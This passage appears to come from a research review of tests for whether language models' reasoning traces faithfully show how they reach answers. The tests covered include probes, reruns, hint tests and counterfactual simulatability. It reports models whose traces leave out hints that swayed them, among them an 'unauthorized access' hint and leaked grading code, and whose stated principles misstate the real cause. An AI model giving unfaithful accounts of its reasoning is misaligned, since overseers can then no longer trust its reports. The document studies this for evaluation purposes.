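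The difference has two other possible explanations. First, if a "Wait" shook the model's confidence, the probe fell below 90% and the trace left the confident group, so that group could contain only second thoughts that changed little. Second, easy questions tend to produce both a confident probe and a trace with few corrections, even if no individual correction is related to a change in the model's leaning.

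Timing within traces should help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no consistent relationship between reconsiderations and shifts in the probe. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations sometimes seemed to come before the shift rather than after it. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the size of shift that counted as large.

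### A leaning is not yet a decision

One of their examples shows how a confident probe can mislead. DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model reviewed the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. A tester who treated 90% confidence as a commitment would have dismissed step 38, the most important step in the trace, as theater.

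A person can also lean towards an answer and then check it. If Sarah's friend thinks "she should go" at once, then asks whether Sarah is too ill to travel, the question isn't a performance even if the answer is no, because a yes could have changed the advice. In a summary of their work, Boppana and colleagues say that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception, and that continuing to reason while confident may be rational if accuracy is all that counts. Their results support this. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the text and kept 97% of the accuracy. The rest of the text therefore made a difference on a few questions, as one would expect of checking.

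Arithmetic is a more extreme case. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied a small model, Olmo-3-7B, at successive stages of its training. On 100 addition problems, two versions of the model got 99% and 98% right without reasoning. When Dalton gave them two-thirds of a reasoning trace and then made them answer, they got only 17% to 22% right, compared with 89% to 96% when they had the complete trace.

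The models may still have had the answer in the middle. Dalton points out that a model interrupted halfway through a sum may give an intermediate figure. A forced answer can therefore miss an answer that the model has, and a probe can detect one that the model will later abandon.

A smaller result from the same experiment is harder to explain away. On ten problems that both versions could solve without reasoning, the earlier version wrote a trace that ended in a wrong answer. After reading the full trace, the earlier version gave that wrong answer on all ten problems and the later version did so on seven. In these cases, the reasoning led the model away from a correct answer it could have given without it.

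Dalton proposes a stricter standard for commitment, under which the forced answer must be correct at a given point and at every later one. At most 18.8% of cases in any group met it by the middle of the trace, and at most 44.4% did by 80% of the way through. These figures probably understate commitment, because the problem of interrupted sums affects them too, and they exclude models that have settled on a wrong answer. But requiring the answer to persist is a good idea, and a tester could apply that requirement to whatever answer the model finally gives.

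### What a probe may be reading

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers in their activations before they write any reasoning, but it is less clear what this encoding represents. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used probes to predict answers from the activations of five small models just before the models began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 on questions about anachronisms and social behavior. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task on which reasoning improved the models' answers most.

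So the probes did best where the question nearly determined the answer. If a sentence puts a telephone in ancient Rome, the activations contain information about telephones and about Rome, and a probe might learn to combine the two even if the model hasn't yet done so. The probe's success would then reflect how easy the question is, not a decision the model has made.

Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a second probe on random answer labels, and it did no better than chance. This control is weak because random labels have no connection to new questions, so a probe trained on them will fail regardless of what it can compute. Their test of forcing the model to answer early is better evidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 could already produce its eventual answer when stopped near the start, so the information was in a form the model could use.

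The same doubt applies to a study by Esakkiraja and colleagues of whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Their probes predicted the action before the first word of reasoning, with a score above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. But the right action depends largely on whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, so a probe could detect a mismatch between the request and the tools.

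They also found that the probe's initial prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, which they take as a sign that the decision came before the reasoning. But the prediction could still have changed in nearly one case in five. Some of those apparent reversals will be errors by the probe, but if a choice between two actions changes anywhere near that often, it isn't settled before the reasoning starts.

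### Steering the early decision

A probe can predict an action even if the activations it reads don't help cause that action. To test whether they do, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations. They averaged the activations from just before reasoning, separately for cases that did and didn't end in a tool call, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to a model's activations should make the model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it should make a call less likely.

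At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A push of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

The text often gave reasons for the imposed decision. One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the steered responses differed from the unsteered ones. In one group of 58 cases where steering had added a tool call and the two judges agreed, 53 of the steered traces contained invented facts, settings or intentions.

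An answer-predictability test would give the volume trace a high score, because its text clearly supports the action that follows. But when steering stopped GLM-Z1-9B from calling a tool on the other benchmark, 24 of 39 reversed cases showed wavering. A reader would see open deliberation in those traces but could not see that steering had changed the outcome.

These results show that the early signal can influence the action, but not that the model had finished deciding before it wrote anything, because the researchers kept applying the push while the model was reasoning. The push may have affected how the model weighed each new point. Consistent with this, Qwen3-4B reversed 26% to 62% of its decisions at the strongest setting when it reasoned first, but only 18% to 29% when it answered without reasoning. It is hard to see why writing out reasoning would make the model easier to steer if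 that reasoning had no effect on the decision. A cleaner test would apply the push only before the model writes its first word.

Many decisions also stayed the same despite the push, and in some groups the traces more than doubled in length. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the original decision was sometimes too strong for the extra reasoning to change. The extra reasoning may instead have counteracted the push, and removing it from the traces where the decision stayed the same would show which explanation is right.

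### Rerunning the model from midway

Having the model finish a trace many times from partway through directly tests whether the trace could still have ended differently, which none of these measurements does.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran the model 50 times from every step, mostly on mathematics problems with small Qwen3 models. They defined a step's importance as the change it makes in the probability of the model's original answer. If 26 of the 50 reruns started just before a step reach that answer, and 47 of the 50 started just after it do, the step has raised the probability from 52% to 94%.

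This is roughly what happened in their opening example. At one point in a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and nothing changed. Later it wrote a sentence that reads almost the same, saying that the error might be in the coordinates of a point. It then found a wrong sign, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

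Language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text did poorly. Only about 2% of steps in the main test were important by the researchers' standard, and the best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum achievable given the noise in the reruns. Training models for the task helped, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. On correct traces, even the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the achievable score. A reader who can't tell whether a line like "maybe I made an error" is decisive or empty has little basis for calling a trace deliberation or theater.

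Reruns and forced answers measure different things, and a tester learns most by using both. For example, the tester could stop Sarah's trace halfway, force an immediate answer many times, and also let the model finish its reasoning many times.

| Immediate answers | Answers after finishing | Likely state of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all "go" | Nearly all "go" | Settled |
| Mixed | Nearly all "go" | Not there yet, but the remaining reasoning reliably leads to "go" |
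| Nearly all "go" | Mixed | Leaning towards "go", and later reasoning can overturn it |
| Mixed | Mixed | Open |

The second row is easy to mistake for the first. Du and colleagues found that 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses had a high chance of success from the first step onwards with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but the high success rate may only mean that the model reasons reliably, because the reruns from the first step include all the reasoning that follows.

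They recognize a related problem with single steps. A model may need to work out part of a logical expression, but if it does so correctly in every rerun, writing that step down changes no probabilities and the step scores zero. The same would happen if a model had to weigh Sarah's promise against her tiredness but always reached the same verdict. Matching reruns therefore don't prove that the reasoning was for show, although diverging reruns are good evidence that an outcome was open.

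Divergence doesn't prove that the model was weighing anything either, since random choices diverge too. But if the reruns that focus on how tired Sarah is tend to end in "rest", the considerations probably partly influence the answer.

In one experiment, Du and colleagues used questions closer to Sarah's. Qwen3-1.7B read 100 personal stories and judged whether the author was in the wrong. In 58% of its traces, at least one step durably changed the probability of the final verdict by more than ten percentage points. When the prompt also suggested a verdict, only 15% of traces had such a step. So the verdict was often still undecided partway through a trace, but usually not when the prompt had suggested one. Human readers strongly agreed about these stories, so the verdict might remain undecided more often with more contested stories.

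### Text after the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues studied what happens after a model stops changing its forced answer. They left out traces in which the model was right without reasoning, so the trace had made a difference in every case they studied. The decisive jump came after 13% to 23% of the text for a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Its timing depended more on model family than on question difficulty, which qualifies Boppana and colleagues' emphasis on difficulty.

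Before the jump, many traces passed through other answers. The model gave these answers an average probability of 0.69, so they were real leanings that further reasoning overturned. After the jump, the text still contained a lot of hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed. This is consistent with the finding that second thoughts are more common in uncertain traces, since a hard problem may produce useful doubts before the model settles on an answer and redundant ones afterwards.

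To test whether the later text affected the answer, the researchers changed some of its numbers by small amounts. With 20% of the numbers altered, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, and with half altered, in 72%. When the researchers removed everything after the jump and altered the same shares of numbers in the remaining text, the model kept its answer in 61% and 27% of runs. The early text mattered more, but the later text could still change the answer. Part of that effect may come from altered copies of the answer. The rest is what one would expect if the model was really checking its work and would have responded to an error.

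Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic figure in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. Across nine models and seven question sets, they compared the model's internal probability of the correct answer with whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two disagreed in 38% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches their detectors flagged, 58% were "confabulated steps", which they describe as text that continues after the model has committed to an answer.

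Their rule for a confabulated step is looser than that description. It requires a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the probability of the correct answer from one step to the next. It doesn't require a commitment, so a step also qualifies if the probability stays near zero after the text has stated the answer. They estimate that 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which a separate detector found no sign that the model had committed to an answer two or more steps before the text gave it. Because they tracked only the correct answer, the measure also can't show when a model committed to a wrong one. The 58% is therefore not the share of mismatches that came after a commitment.

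Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of steps that met only this rule left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Many of these steps therefore contributed little to the right answer, whatever the model's state at the time.

Li and colleagues also gave 300 traces to three language models acting as judges. The judges' majority label matched the detectors' label in only 24% of cases, and 82% of all the judges' labels were "premature convergence". The researchers argue that performative steps look like legitimate deliberation to anyone who reads only the text. But premature convergence means that the model settled on its answer early, so the judges were hardly mistaking these traces for open deliberation. The judges also saw summary signals from the detectors, not just the text, and they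 labeled whole traces while the detectors labeled steps. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary reader would miss.

### When the reader fails

Suppose a tester stops Sarah's trace at several points and records how often the model then answers "go", its final answer in the full trace. A reader shown the same partial traces gives "go" a 50% probability until the verdict appears in the last sentence.

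If the model is at 97% on "go" from the first sentence onwards, the reader has missed a commitment the model had already made. The trace reads as undecided when the model wasn't, so a low score for the opening is fair. But that score is only evidence that the trace misrepresents when the model decided. The promise may still be the real reason for "go", and the later paragraphs may be a genuine check.

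If the model instead stays near 60% to the end, the curve is just as flat, but the model is close to undecided, so the reader's failure to predict the answer is not evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

When the model's curve is still rising, the tester has to compare it with the reader's at each point. Suppose the model is at 60% after the paragraph about the promise and the reader is at 50%. So far, the gap is little evidence against the trace. If the model then climbs to 97% during the paragraph about tiredness while the reader stays at 50%, something the text doesn't show settled the answer for the model in that paragraph. Perhaps the model treated Sarah as only a little tired and didn't write that down. Finding where the curves separate shows the tester where to look for what the trace left out, which a single score for the whole trace can't do.

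Nobody appears to have plotted these curves together for questions without a correct answer. Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice tests with an answer key. Du and colleagues' experiment with personal stories included reruns, but no reader predicted the verdict at each step.

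## Changing the question and checking the trace

If a model really weighed how tired Sarah is, making her more tired should eventually change its answer. Testers can check this with two kinds of counterfactual-intervention test. In a hint test, the tester adds something that sways the answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. In a changed-question test, a reader sees the model's original answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. Neither test requires guessing the original answer, so a trace isn't penalized merely for being balanced.

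### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. It has four steps.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The tester asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A."
3. The tester keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge, usually another model, checks whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the trace counts as unfaithful.

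In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some hints were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned hints of that type 41% of the time and R1 19%.

The unfaithful traces were substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model can discuss the options at length and still leave out what changed its answer. More training on hard mathematics and coding problems raised the faithfulness rate at first, but it leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

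### Hints and close calls

Suppose a user adds, "I think she should stay at home," and the model switches from "go" to "rest". Its trace discusses the promise and the tiredness but not the remark. If the remark caused the switch, the trace omits a decisive factor, and the hint test should penalize it even if the model weighed the other factors carefully.

When the decision is close, it is harder to tell whether the remark changed the answer. Suppose the model answers "go" 60% of the time without the remark and 50% of the time with it. The tester asks once each way and keeps the pairs that switch from "go" to "rest". With the remark, the model answers "rest" 50% of the time, but it would have done so 40% of the time anyway, so the remark didn't cause about four in five of the switches. In those cases, a trace that omits the remark is accurate but still counts as unfaithful under a simple hint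 test.

Chen and colleagues corrected their scores for accidental switches, but the correction assumes that these switches are spread evenly across the options. When the top two options are close, most accidental switches go to the runner-up, so the correction is too small if the hint points there. Asking the question many times with and without the hint avoids this problem, because the tester can see how far the hint moved the model's answers.

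Hint tests also tend to select cases in which the other reasons are nearly balanced, because a weak hint can change the answer only in those cases. Many of the cases left after the third step will therefore be ones in which the hint was a small consideration that happened to decide the answer. The trace may describe all the larger considerations correctly and still fail the test.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

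Zaman and Srivastava think a hint's absence from a trace may show only that the trace is incomplete, because a model's computation is spread across many parts of the network. A trace has to compress that computation into a line of text, so it will leave out some real influences.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the switched answers came with a trace that didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these traces. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, and in as many as 60% in one. They also used Tutek and colleagues' method of making a model unlearn one step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that this method could assess contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

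To measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace, they swapped traces between the question with the hint and the question without it. Here x is the question without the hint, x_h is the question with it, c and c_h are the traces the model wrote for x and x_h, and p_h is the probability of the hinted answer.

direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

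The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect comes from leaving the hint out but giving the model the trace it wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers, but a trace can do that without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The user's remark might lead the model to dwell on Sarah's tiredness, and what it writes about her tiredness might then push it towards "rest". Someone who reads the trace learns that the tiredness counted for a lot, but not that the model gave it more weight because the user wanted Sarah to stay at home.

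Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces ending in the hinted answer mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference. They take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that random mentions wouldn't produce such different curves for different hints.

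Random mentions could produce both results. The chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint can't fall as k grows. At k = 16, it would be 0.89 for a model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces, but only 0.03 for one that did so in 0.2%. The curves may therefore show only that models mention some hints more often than others. A user normally reads one trace, and isn't helped if one of the other fifteen would have mentioned the hint.

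The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces is still useful for judging deliberation, because a hint test scores a trace that omits only the user's remark the same as one whose stated reasons had no effect. But both traces mislead a tester who needs to know why the model changed its answer.

### Hints that take work to use

The hints in these experiments are so simple that a model can understand them without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, tests harder ones. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta, in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser and add 4 to get the answer. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that it was unlikely to guess. If it got one right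 when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness, under which a trace passed if the model either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 traces where the model couldn't use the clue without written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to mention that it used a clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

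A separate model then read each problem and trace, without seeing any clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on clues that the models could understand at once, so it could usually detect that a clue was used even when the trace omitted it.

These results came from an artificial setup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a special prompt to make models use them. The detection result also may not carry over to Sarah's question. When a model fails to solve a hard problem but still gives the right number, the gap in the derivation is easy to spot. If the model answers "rest", there may be no visible gap, because it can always make a plausible case for resting. The user's remark is also a very simple hint, so the model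 doesn't need to work through it in writing.

### Do current models still follow hints?

A hint test produces no data if models ignore the hints. Mayne and colleagues argue that leading models now ignore them and that the test "no longer works" on these models. They cite Anthropic's statement, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness.

A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment, run on 30 models, suggests that the test still works, although some hints no longer do. All 30 models followed some hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, and much less often when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to a user's opinion, but it followed a marker placed next to an incorrect option on 24% of questions, and leaked grading code had an even larger effect.

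The replication also showed that the results depend on the judge. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 analyzed a contract-law question, settled on option B and noted that the metadata confirmed it. One judge model counted the trace as faithful because it relied on the hint, but another didn't because the legal analysis alone would have led to B. When a hint and a legal argument support the same answer, a judge can't tell from the text which one the model needed.

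These questions all had correct answers, which limits how much a user's opinion should matter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used personal stories and asked models to judge whether the writer was in the wrong. For each of two Qwen models, the researchers collected 150 cases in which the user's stated opinion made the matching verdict at least 50 percentage points more common. When asked afterwards to explain the verdict, the models almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, including in 150 cases per model where the opinion had made little or no difference. The Qwen models replied without a reasoning trace, but the result suggests that hints still influence answers to questions like Sarah's, and that an outside reader can easily see influence where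 there was none.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Suppose the model has told Sarah to go, and the tester then adds that she has just worked three night shifts in a row. The model changes its answer to "rest". A reader who knows the original answer has to predict the new one using one of three explanations.

| Explanation for "go" | Reader's likely prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
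| She promised, and promises should be kept | Go | No |
| She promised, but she is also tired, and it's nearly even | Rest | Yes |
| She's only a little tired, so the promise matters more | Rest | Yes |

The one-sided explanation does better than the nearly even one in an answer-predictability test, but worse in this one. The reader already knows the model's answer and needs to know what could have changed it, and the discussion of the losing side contains that information. Revealing the original answer also doesn't improve an explanation's score, so the leakage that Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability corrects for isn't a problem.

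Close calls can also do well. Suppose the model answers "go" to the original question only 60% of the time but answers "rest" after the night shifts 98% of the time. No reader could reliably predict the original answer, but a reader who knows that the reasons were nearly even can predict the effect of a large change. If the change is small and the new question is also a close call, the new answer is hard to predict too.

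How much the changed question differs from the original also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps the background text and asks a different question about it. If the new question is too different, the reader needs to know things that the explanation had no reason to include. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

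The reader may also be able to answer the new question without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that explanations helped most clearly when the possible answers were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. If the tester changed the question so that Sarah had a high fever, most readers would predict "rest" regardless of the explanation, and the test would reveal little about it.

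### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues used this design to test 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Six datasets were tables of real data. One question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease, and others asked whether an employee would leave or how much a person earned. For each question, they found another record in the same table that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000.

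Five other models acted as readers. Each was given the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicted the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy from adding the explanation, divided by the largest improvement possible.

For Qwen 3 32B, the readers' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of about 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, which gives an NSG of 35.6%. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar before-and-after comparison with both people and models as readers,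 and also found that explanations helped.

Most of these results concern short explanations written for the user, not reasoning traces. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models, the traces also helped readers, but consistently less. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. Mayne and colleagues suggest that readers had trouble finding the relevant parts of the traces, and that a model asked for an explanation concentrates on the features that mattered. This qualifies the claim that the test suits deliberation. The test may still penalize a trace that takes many words to reach its criteria, though it doesn't penalize one for presenting both sides.

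### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a reader, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The readers did slightly worse, with NSG falling by between 1.7 points for Gemma and 4.3 points for the GPT-5 models. The drop was statistically significant in every family.

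Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions, but their figures show that little of the gain depends on it. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with ones borrowed from other models, so borrowed explanations provided 88% of the gain. For the other model families, the share was between 91% and 95%. A borrowed explanation can't be a record of the tested model's reasoning, so most of a high NSG is not evidence of faithfulness. The small difference between the scores with a model's own explanations and with borrowed ones is better evidence.

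A tester could apply the same comparison to the trace about Sarah by asking another model that also chose "go" to explain its answer. If that explanation predicts the effect of the night shifts as well as the first model's trace does, the trace may contain only the reasons anyone would give.

### When an explanation points the wrong way

In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, but gender was not part of the explanation.

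An answer-predictability test would score this explanation highly because it clearly supports the original choice. Changing the question shows that the stated principle probably didn't determine that choice.

"Probably" is needed because each model answered each question only once. With four lives on each side, the choice might have been close, and GPT-5.2 might have reversed it by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same reversal on the same pair, which makes a gender preference more likely. Asking each version 20 times would settle whether the reversal was due to chance.

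Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful when all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases for the models they list. The figure includes cases in which the readers were already wrong without the explanation and it merely failed to correct them, as well as cases in which an inconsistent model gave an unusual answer that nobody could have predicted.

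### How much inconsistency explains

To measure the consistency ceiling, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer all the changed questions many times.

| Model | NSG | Consistency ceiling | Share of the shortfall due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 14% |

The last column compares how far the ceiling and the score each fall below 100%. For Qwen, the score falls 64.4 points below, and no reader could have gained 22.2 of those points. So inconsistency explains part of the shortfall, but not most of it.

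Unfaithfulness doesn't necessarily explain the rest of the gap. A short account of why one patient probably has heart disease can't cover every way the next patient might differ, and the readers also made mistakes. The remaining gap combines omissions, misleading statements and poor reading, and the published scores don't separate them.

Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful model would report any uncertainty when explaining its choice, and that they never saw this happen. Even when the models were inconsistent, their explanations presented the choice as settled. The experiment therefore doesn't seem to have produced any honest accounts of close calls, which answer-predictability tests are most likely to penalize.

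### The low score on moral dilemmas

Averaged over the 18 models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, the lowest of the seven datasets. The dilemmas are the questions most like Sarah's, so it matters whether NSG was low on them because of unfaithfulness or because the choices were close.

The ceilings cover all seven datasets together, so we can't use them to judge the 6% score on the dilemmas. That score might be near the best possible if the models contradicted themselves much more often on dilemmas than on medical records, but it would be poor if their answers were consistent.

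Some evidence suggests that close calls aren't the whole explanation. NSG was significantly below zero for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so its explanations made the readers' predictions considerably worse. If the models had been choosing at random, their explanations would have barely changed the readers' accuracy, and NSG would have been close to zero. This suggests that the stated principles were often misleading, as in the case of the four men and four women.

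Mayne and colleagues note that earlier research also found models less faithful on ethical questions. In a smaller experiment with questions about social stereotypes, they got similarly low scores, 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They warn that the datasets differ too much in difficulty and variety to support firm conclusions. Unlike the other pairs, each pair of dilemmas had the same kinds of characters in different numbers, so a reader needed to know how the model traded off lives, but an explanation might give only a general rule.

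Social pressure is another possible cause, if models have learned not to admit certain preferences, but the evidence for this is weak. On the income questions, explanations were no more likely to mislead all five readers when the changed feature was sex, race or age than when it was something else. They were more likely to do so when it was education or occupation, which suggests that some factors are hard to explain.

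### Behaviors found in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues, in a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested explanations of behavior that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 replies to each. An investigating model picks out surprising behavior, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, collecting 30 new replies to each version.

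In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 replies. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

The researchers then gave readers a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. This question is better for close calls than the one in Mayne and colleagues' test, because the reader predicts a change in frequency rather than a single answer. A reader can therefore be fully correct about a model that says "go" 60% of the time before an edit and 5% of the time after it.

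The selection of cases is less favorable to deliberation. An edit counted as having an effect if it moved the frequency by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. Edits in between were left out. If Sarah's tiredness lowered the frequency of "go" by 25 points and her mother's health raised it by 30, neither would have appeared in the test. Further filters removed cases with vague causes or unstable behavior, although the main conclusions were the same without these filters. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the behaviors were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories.

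Readers who saw only the conversation scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not help them do better. Neither did the model's own explanations, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since they studied mistakes and oddities in open-ended replies, while Mayne and colleagues studied classifications of structured records. The readers also had different information before they saw the explanations. Mayne and colleagues' readers had only a one-word answer, while Karvonen and colleagues' readers had the full reply and any reasons it contained.

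Training a model on the investigators' findings made its explanations more specific but not reliably better. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident claims that were often wrong. Another method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, trains models directly on how well their reasoning predicts their behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on one small model with its reasoning turned on, and two of the cases they describe involve choices without a correct answer. In one, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, writing in its trace that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. A reader could easily have predicted the choice from the trace, but the stated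 reason wasn't the main cause.

In the other case, a user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies, and 27 of its 30 traces didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking version appeared in only 3 of 30 replies. Most of the Wilson traces omitted the choice rather than making a false claim about it, so even a careful reader could not have recovered it from them.

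### Which deliberative traces pass

Whether a trace passes either kind of test depends on what the tester changes. The table assumes that a hint test adds one hint and a changed-question test alters one of the considerations.

| Trace | Hint test | Changed-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both sides and gives the true deciding reason | Passes, unless a planted hint also mattered and the trace omits it | Passes |
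| Honest account of a close call | Passes if the answer doesn't switch, but can fail because of a chance switch | Passes if the change is large, but can fail if the new question is also close |
| Balanced, with a hidden cause | Fails only if the planted hint is the hidden cause | Fails if the change affects the hidden cause, but may pass otherwise |
| One-sided, with a false reason | Fails only if the planted hint is the real cause | Fails if the change affects either the stated reason or the real one |
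| Several reasons, each enough for the answer | Usually never tested, because a hint is unlikely to change the answer | Passes if it's clear that each reason is enough, but otherwise a reader may expect removing one to change the answer |

When a decision is genuinely close, the tester should, for both columns, ask the original and changed questions many times and compare how often the model gives each answer. If a hint moves "go" from 60% to 58%, it need not appear in the trace. If a night shift moves "go" from 60% to 2%, that drop needs to be consistent with the trace's reasoning about tiredness.

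The hidden causes are harder to test for because the tester has to think of them. In Sarah's case, the obvious things to change are her promise, her tiredness and her mother's health. If the model chose "go" because the user had listed it last, the tester could get the expected answers to all three changes and still miss the real cause. Testers should also vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the options and the user's apparent preference.

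## Moral dilemmas and other close decisions

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with one right answer, which a model can often get right without weighing competing considerations, but a moral dilemma requires weighing them. Explanations also helped Mayne and colleagues' readers least on dilemmas, with a gain of only 6.0%. A faithful trace about a dilemma has to name considerations that affected the choice, so testers need to know whether the considerations in these traces have any effect on it.

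### Adding and removing a priority

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, looked for such effects by editing traces. In each scene, an event threatens a fragile object and also involves a person or animal at little risk, and the model must say which it would deal with first. For example, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. Four human raters always chose to deal with the object first, though the researchers had screened the scenes partly for that preference. Models often chose the dog, and the researchers don't call either choice wrong.

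Some models often changed their decision when asked the same question again. In four attempts without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B gave each answer at least once on 69% of the questions.

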